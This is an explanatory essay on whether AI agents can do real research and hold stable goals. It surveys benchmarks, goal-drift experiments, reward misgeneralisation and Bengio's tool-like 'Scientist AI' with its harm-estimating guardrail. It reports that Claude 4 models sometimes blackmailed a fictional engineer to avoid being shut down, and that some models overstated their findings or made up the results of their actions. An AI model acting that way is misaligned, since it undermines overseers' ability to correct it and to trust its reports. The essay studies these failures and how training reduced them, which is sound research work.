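AI companies now use agents for their own research, which tests them outside benchmarks. The November post in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) series estimates that in October, agents finished without human help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models.

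A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours. In METR's tests, models from the same year had a horizon of about a week. The investor Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is even larger when users want reliability. At 80% success, the internal horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while estimates based on METR's tests are 33 and 41 times longer. Naam inferred those longer estimates from the models' scores on another index, not from METR measurements, so the exact ratios are less certain than the direction of the gap.

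Some of the difference comes from how the tasks are given to the agent. METR writes tasks that are complete, clear and automatically checkable, while a researcher's request may depend on last week's conversation or may be impossible. Task length doesn't seem to be the main problem. If OpenAI's agents failed at a constant rate per minute of work, a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks would imply 80% on tasks of about 50 minutes, but they reach 80% only on tasks of 16 minutes. They fail more short tasks than a constant rate predicts, as one would expect if missing background or a badly specified request can ruin a job of any length. These failures make agents less useful for real work, but a new employee without the background would fail at some of the same tasks.

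In October 2026, Epoch AI gave models the harder task of inventing a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated what they had found. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent one.

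This evidence covers one method and a handful of models, and most human researchers set the same problem would probably fail too. The overstated write-ups may be more informative, because an agent that misjudges its own findings can't tell which line of research to continue, however well it runs the experiments. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI also gave six leading models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

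OpenAI seems to divide work between people and AI in a similar way. In a September 2026 post, also titled *Research acceleration*, it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

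### Why acting came later

One possible reason for the lag is that models had too little to learn from. People publish finished programs and papers, but seldom a record of the attempts that led to them. The experiment by Qin and colleagues that added agent records to pretraining supports this explanation, although the texts also became longer, which complicates the result. Differences between fields support it too. Models improved fastest in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and developers can generate unlimited practice, and more slowly where success is vague or takes months to confirm. But OpenAI's agents fail at most inference code, which is also programming, so practice that a computer can check is a large part of the explanation but not all of it.

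The sceptic's explanation was that models lacked an ability as hard to build as language itself. If that were right, time horizons should have stayed close to zero until somebody built it. METR instead found that they grew exponentially from GPT-2 in 2019 onwards, while companies were mainly making better predictors. Narrower versions of the explanation are still plausible. Poor perception holds agents back on screens and in kitchens, and the tasks that GPT-5 failed every time must have required something it lacked.

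It may also be that few people had seriously tried. METR's time horizons have doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but its newer estimate for models released since 2024 is 89 days. In late 2024, companies began training models on a large scale to reason by rewarding correct answers. At the 196-day rate, GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes would have grown to about two and a half hours by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours, roughly five times as long. The faster rate depends partly on the choice of tasks, and METR's previous set gave a doubling time of 109 days.

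Computing power was not the obstacle either, since DeepSeek's reinforcement learning added only about 4% to the cost of pretraining. Enthusiasm for agents was already strong before 2024, but much of it went into elaborate scaffolds and search programs, which helped less than retraining did. The same retraining probably would not have worked on a much weaker model, because reinforcement learning has nothing to reward until the model sometimes succeeds.

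This evidence suggests that models could learn to act fairly quickly once they understood language well enough and had somewhere to practise. It took several years because good practice was scarce and developers were slow to create it. This explanation is strongest for programming and weakest for judgement, where nobody yet knows how to produce practice in bulk. Models are improving at judgement too. A year before METR's November tests, every model's attempts at designing an evaluation were "clearly below the bar", and Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar".

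## Is the result goal-directed, and where does its goal sit?

An agent can finish a task without a goal that lasts beyond it. A program that replays the clicks for buying a ticket on one website works until someone redesigns the site. An agent with the goal of getting a ticket would find the new button or try another website, and would stop once it had the ticket.

We test whether an agent can finish tasks by setting it a task and checking the result, as SWE-bench Verified does. We test for a lasting goal by changing the situation while the goal stays the same. For example, we might take the usual website offline or send the agent an email with reasons to stay at home, and see whether it still gets the ticket. We should also try different goals in the same situation, because an agent told to cancel the trip ought to behave differently on the same page.

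### Do models use the abilities they have?

A poor result can mean that an agent isn't able to do a task or that it isn't really trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's result with the best it could have achieved with the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are weak.

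In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several toy blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm tall and each measurement is typically off by 10%, so it helps to measure every block several times. Suppose random pairs average 15 cm, and the model can measure well enough to average 17 cm but actually averages 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. To estimate R*, the average height the model could reach (17 cm here), the researchers tested how accurately each model measured a block when that was its only job, then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy.

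Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got 11.32 cm for one of them, although no block was taller than 10 cm. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but started building without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" made its towers taller, but still shorter than its abilities allowed.

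The measure seems to capture something other than ability. GPT-4o built almost any arrangement it was told to build, but when it also had to choose the arrangement, it did no better than models that were worse builders. The ranking of the models also stayed roughly the same across four tasks. A low score may partly reflect a competing aim, though, since developers also train models to keep their answers short. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because they often made up the results of their actions, so the scores come from a generation of models that has since been replaced.

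### Keeping a goal under pressure

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it by having four models manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed the models to pursue one goal, such as making the most profit, while showing them news stories and emails in favor of another, such as cutting carbon emissions. The drift score is how much this pressure reduces the share of available money that the agent invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% without pressure to 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

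When the instructions only stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models drifted most. Adding that profit was the "one and only goal" removed nearly all the drift. The drift returned in a harder test, where the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched almost perfectly even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16.

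When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, which suggests that the agents didn't drift mainly because the instructions were so far back in the text. When the researchers kept the incoming messages and replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, the drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. They therefore think that the models were mainly copying the pattern of their earlier actions, though most of the correlations behind this weren't statistically significant. We would expect a text predictor to copy in this way, since a record of sixteen purchases of polluting companies' shares probably continues with another.

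Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). Emails and news stories no longer had much effect, and the models showed practically no drift over 30 rounds. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, even though their instructions still stated the original goal. Models that reasoned first resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. In the longest version of the switching test, only GPT-5.1 did. The others often identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the wrong shares they already held.

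In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in a model's instructions halfway through its own run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal when it answered directly, but usually switched when it reasoned first. This suggests that it persisted because it was continuing the pattern of its earlier actions rather than because it was strongly committed to the old goal, so persistence alone is poor evidence of a goal.

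Drift on long tasks remains an unsolved problem. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) points out that drift is hard to catch in progress because each step looks plausible at the time.

### A goal written into a search program

In a search wrapper, the goal is in the value function, where anyone can read and replace it. *Proposal* recommends tree search around a raw language model for this reason. Its program holds a conversation with a person who gives it a score at the end, and searches for the messages that lead to the highest score. The language model predicts both the person's replies and the score. If we replace the question about the score with one about whether the person will donate to charity, the same program searches for messages that lead to a donation. *Proposal* contrasts this with models trained on human ratings, whose goals are much harder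 to state.

The program pursues the model's *prediction* of the score rather than the score itself, and searching through many options tends to find the ones whose value the model overestimates. Suppose 100 plans each have a 50% chance of success, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest estimate will average about 75%, but that plan will still succeed only half the time. With 1,000 plans, the highest estimate rises to about 82%, but the chosen plan is no more likely to succeed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls such plans "false treasures" because they are good only in the model. Similarly, CodeLlama got fewer database questions right when its own ratings guided a tree search.

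The predictor can also complicate a goal that looks simple. *Proposal* considers adding text in which powerful aliens arrive and announce that they will score the agent on how willingly it accepts correction. A good predictor might infer that the text came from the program it is part of, and nobody knows what it would then predict.

### A goal learned from rewards

In reinforcement learning, rewards help to shape the model's weights, but the reward is part of the training program and is absent once training ends. The weights may then produce behaviour that earned high rewards in training but aims at something other than reward.

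In the best-known example, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward in training, so the reward couldn't determine which of them the agent learned.

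A language model's aims are harder to identify, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had the model find its way to a goal square in a maze drawn as text. Rotating or mirroring the maze made no significant difference to how well it did, as we would expect if it was aiming for the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and got through every time.

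The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In another maze, where the key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model collected it about two thirds of the time. Keys are usually useful in games and stories, so the model may have learned to treat them as worth fetching. The experiment can't show whether this came from pretraining or from later training.

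Looking inside the model helps a little in finding its goal. The researchers could reconstruct several planned moves from its activations, along with a rough map showing the positions of the agent and the goal. Before the model reasoned, its activations contained more of the map and the longer plan, and afterwards they mostly reflected the next move. But the researchers had put the goal in the prompt and knew what to look for. Finding a goal that nobody wrote down is much harder. Behaviour alone can't identify the goal either, because an agent may fail from lack of ability, and an agent with other aims may behave well whenever that serves those aims.

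The formula for the best solution under a drift penalty suggests another way to read a trained goal. Rearranged, it gives

r(x) = β · ln( p(x) / p₀(x) ) + constant

so comparing a retrained model with the original reveals what the training in effect taught it to favour. If β is 0.1 and training made one email 20 times likelier while leaving another unchanged, the first has an implied reward 0.3 higher. In principle, we could calculate this for situations that never occurred in training and see whether the implied reward still matches the intended one. But the formula is exact only if training reached the best solution, and a list of favoured outputs is still a long way from a description of a goal.

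Language models also have preferences that nobody intended to give them, and these might act as goals. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether models' preferences motivate their behaviour, and reports a gap between the two across a range of recent models, though not the most advanced. This is evidence against strong hidden goals in those models, at least in the environments tested.

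### A goal that belongs to a character

In a conditioned predictor, the goal belongs to the character it is writing and lasts only as long as that character does.

A character's intentions are especially likely to change when they aren't written down. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), models played a game like twenty questions in which they secretly chose something and answered questions about it. Most of them changed their choice in every game, and the rate ranged from about 17% to over 50% of turns. Models trained to reason were often worse. An agent can reread a goal in its instructions, but it has to work out an unwritten choice again on each turn.

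Anthropic found a more serious failure of this kind in 2025, when it placed models in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model played a company's AI that learned it was about to be shut down and that an engineer was having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations and so didn't cover an AI acting on its own with tools. On this account, the model treated the unfamiliar prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story probably would.

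They tested this by changing the AI's name. Claude Sonnet 4 often misbehaved when the story called the AI Claude, but it misbehaved considerably more when the story used another name. If training had put a goal into the model as a whole, the name shouldn't have mattered. Part of the good behaviour evidently belonged to a character called Claude, which the model could stop playing.

### How far trained aims carry over

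To reduce misbehaviour, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted nearly the same temptations as those in the test. This lowered the model's rate of misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of them lowered it to about 1%. But training on near-copies of the test did not improve the model's results in separate audits of its behaviour.

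Training worked better with a very different set of examples, in which a *person* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on three million tokens of this advice did as well on the test as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies, and it also improved the audit results. The quality of the explanations mattered most. The rate of misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

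In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand. As in the coin experiment, the same good behaviour is compatible with several aims, and an explanation can help determine which one the model learns.

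So an aim can carry over to quite different situations if the training includes the reasons for it. But the transfer is incomplete. Claude Opus 4.5 still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes itself. Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments mainly on Anthropic's smaller models, and they note that the methods may work less well as models become more capable. Their results also can't rule out misbehaviour in situations the tests don't cover.

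### Can a predictor stay a tool?

If a trained goal is hard to read and may not carry over, it might be better not to give a predictor a goal at all. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a well-known case for this in 2012. He distinguished an agent from a *tool* such as Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but does nothing to make you drive that way. A very capable AI could similarly calculate which action would best achieve something and leave the decision to a person.

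In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), gwern replied that agents would outcompete tools. An agent is faster and cheaper because it doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step. It is also likely to become more intelligent, because it can choose what to learn from, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time. The first argument has held up well, since companies now sell agents to do work that chatbots used to only advise on. R1-Zero gives some support to the second, because reinforcement learning taught it when to check its work and change its approach, which made it much better at answering questions.

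Bengio and colleagues revived the idea of AI as a tool in 2025 with a design they call Scientist AI. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of things a system can do) and goal-directedness, and argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control. Scientist AI is supposed to have intelligence, very limited affordances and no goals.

One component of the system generates theories to explain the data and weights each by its fit and simplicity. The other takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the weighted theories. If two theories have equal weight, and an action has a 10% chance of causing harm under the first and no chance under the second, the system returns a 5% chance of harm, whereas a model that used only the second theory would return zero.

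A base model also lacks goals, but it predicts what people write. Scientist AI is meant to treat "someone wrote that the bridge is safe" as a fact to explain, and the bridge being safe as only one possible cause. It would therefore avoid imitating human motives, which seems to explain the blackmail. It would also retain nothing from one question to the next. Scientist AI is still mostly a plan, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown the necessary methods work at the scale of today's largest models.

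They also answer gwern's argument about learning. The system can calculate which experiment would best distinguish between the leading theories, and people can then carry it out. The system needs no goal beyond answering the question, but because this relies on people to run the experiment, it doesn't answer the point about speed and cost.

Even a system that only answers questions can influence events. If it publishes a forecast that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast true. A forecast that the bank will survive might also have come true. When either forecast would be accurate, accuracy doesn't determine which one the system gives, so it would in effect be choosing between two futures. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system instead what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

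### Adding a loop

A more basic objection is that anyone could turn a human-level text predictor into an agent. An action loop could repeatedly prompt it to predict what someone pursuing a goal would do next, and a search program could use its probabilities as a value function. For post-trained language models, a loop of about a hundred lines of code was enough for most programming tasks.

Bengio and colleagues accept this and describe the loop themselves. A well-designed Scientist AI might make a better agent than a base model. The model imitating the stock trader failed because it had learned how often shares rise when a trader buys, not how often they would rise if the model itself bought. Scientist AI is supposed to learn causes, so it could estimate the effect of buying, and the better it did this, the more useful it would be inside a search.

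Part of their answer is a technical guardrail. A second copy of Scientist AI would estimate the chance that a question, answer or action leads to harm, and block it if the chance is too high. This guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the system it checks, and it would have to assess where a series of actions is leading. If it approves 1,000 steps that each carry an independent 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. Bengio and colleagues want it to estimate long-term harm, but goal drift shows that a bad course can be hard to recognise when each step looks plausible.

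They add that technical measures aren't enough, and that security, regulation and international treaties must prevent people from building unguarded agents. This concedes most of the objection. Leaving goals out of a predictor may prevent it from *accidentally* becoming an agent, which matters if trained goals are as unreliable as the blackmail experiments suggest. But anyone with a copy of the system could add the loop and leave out the guardrail.
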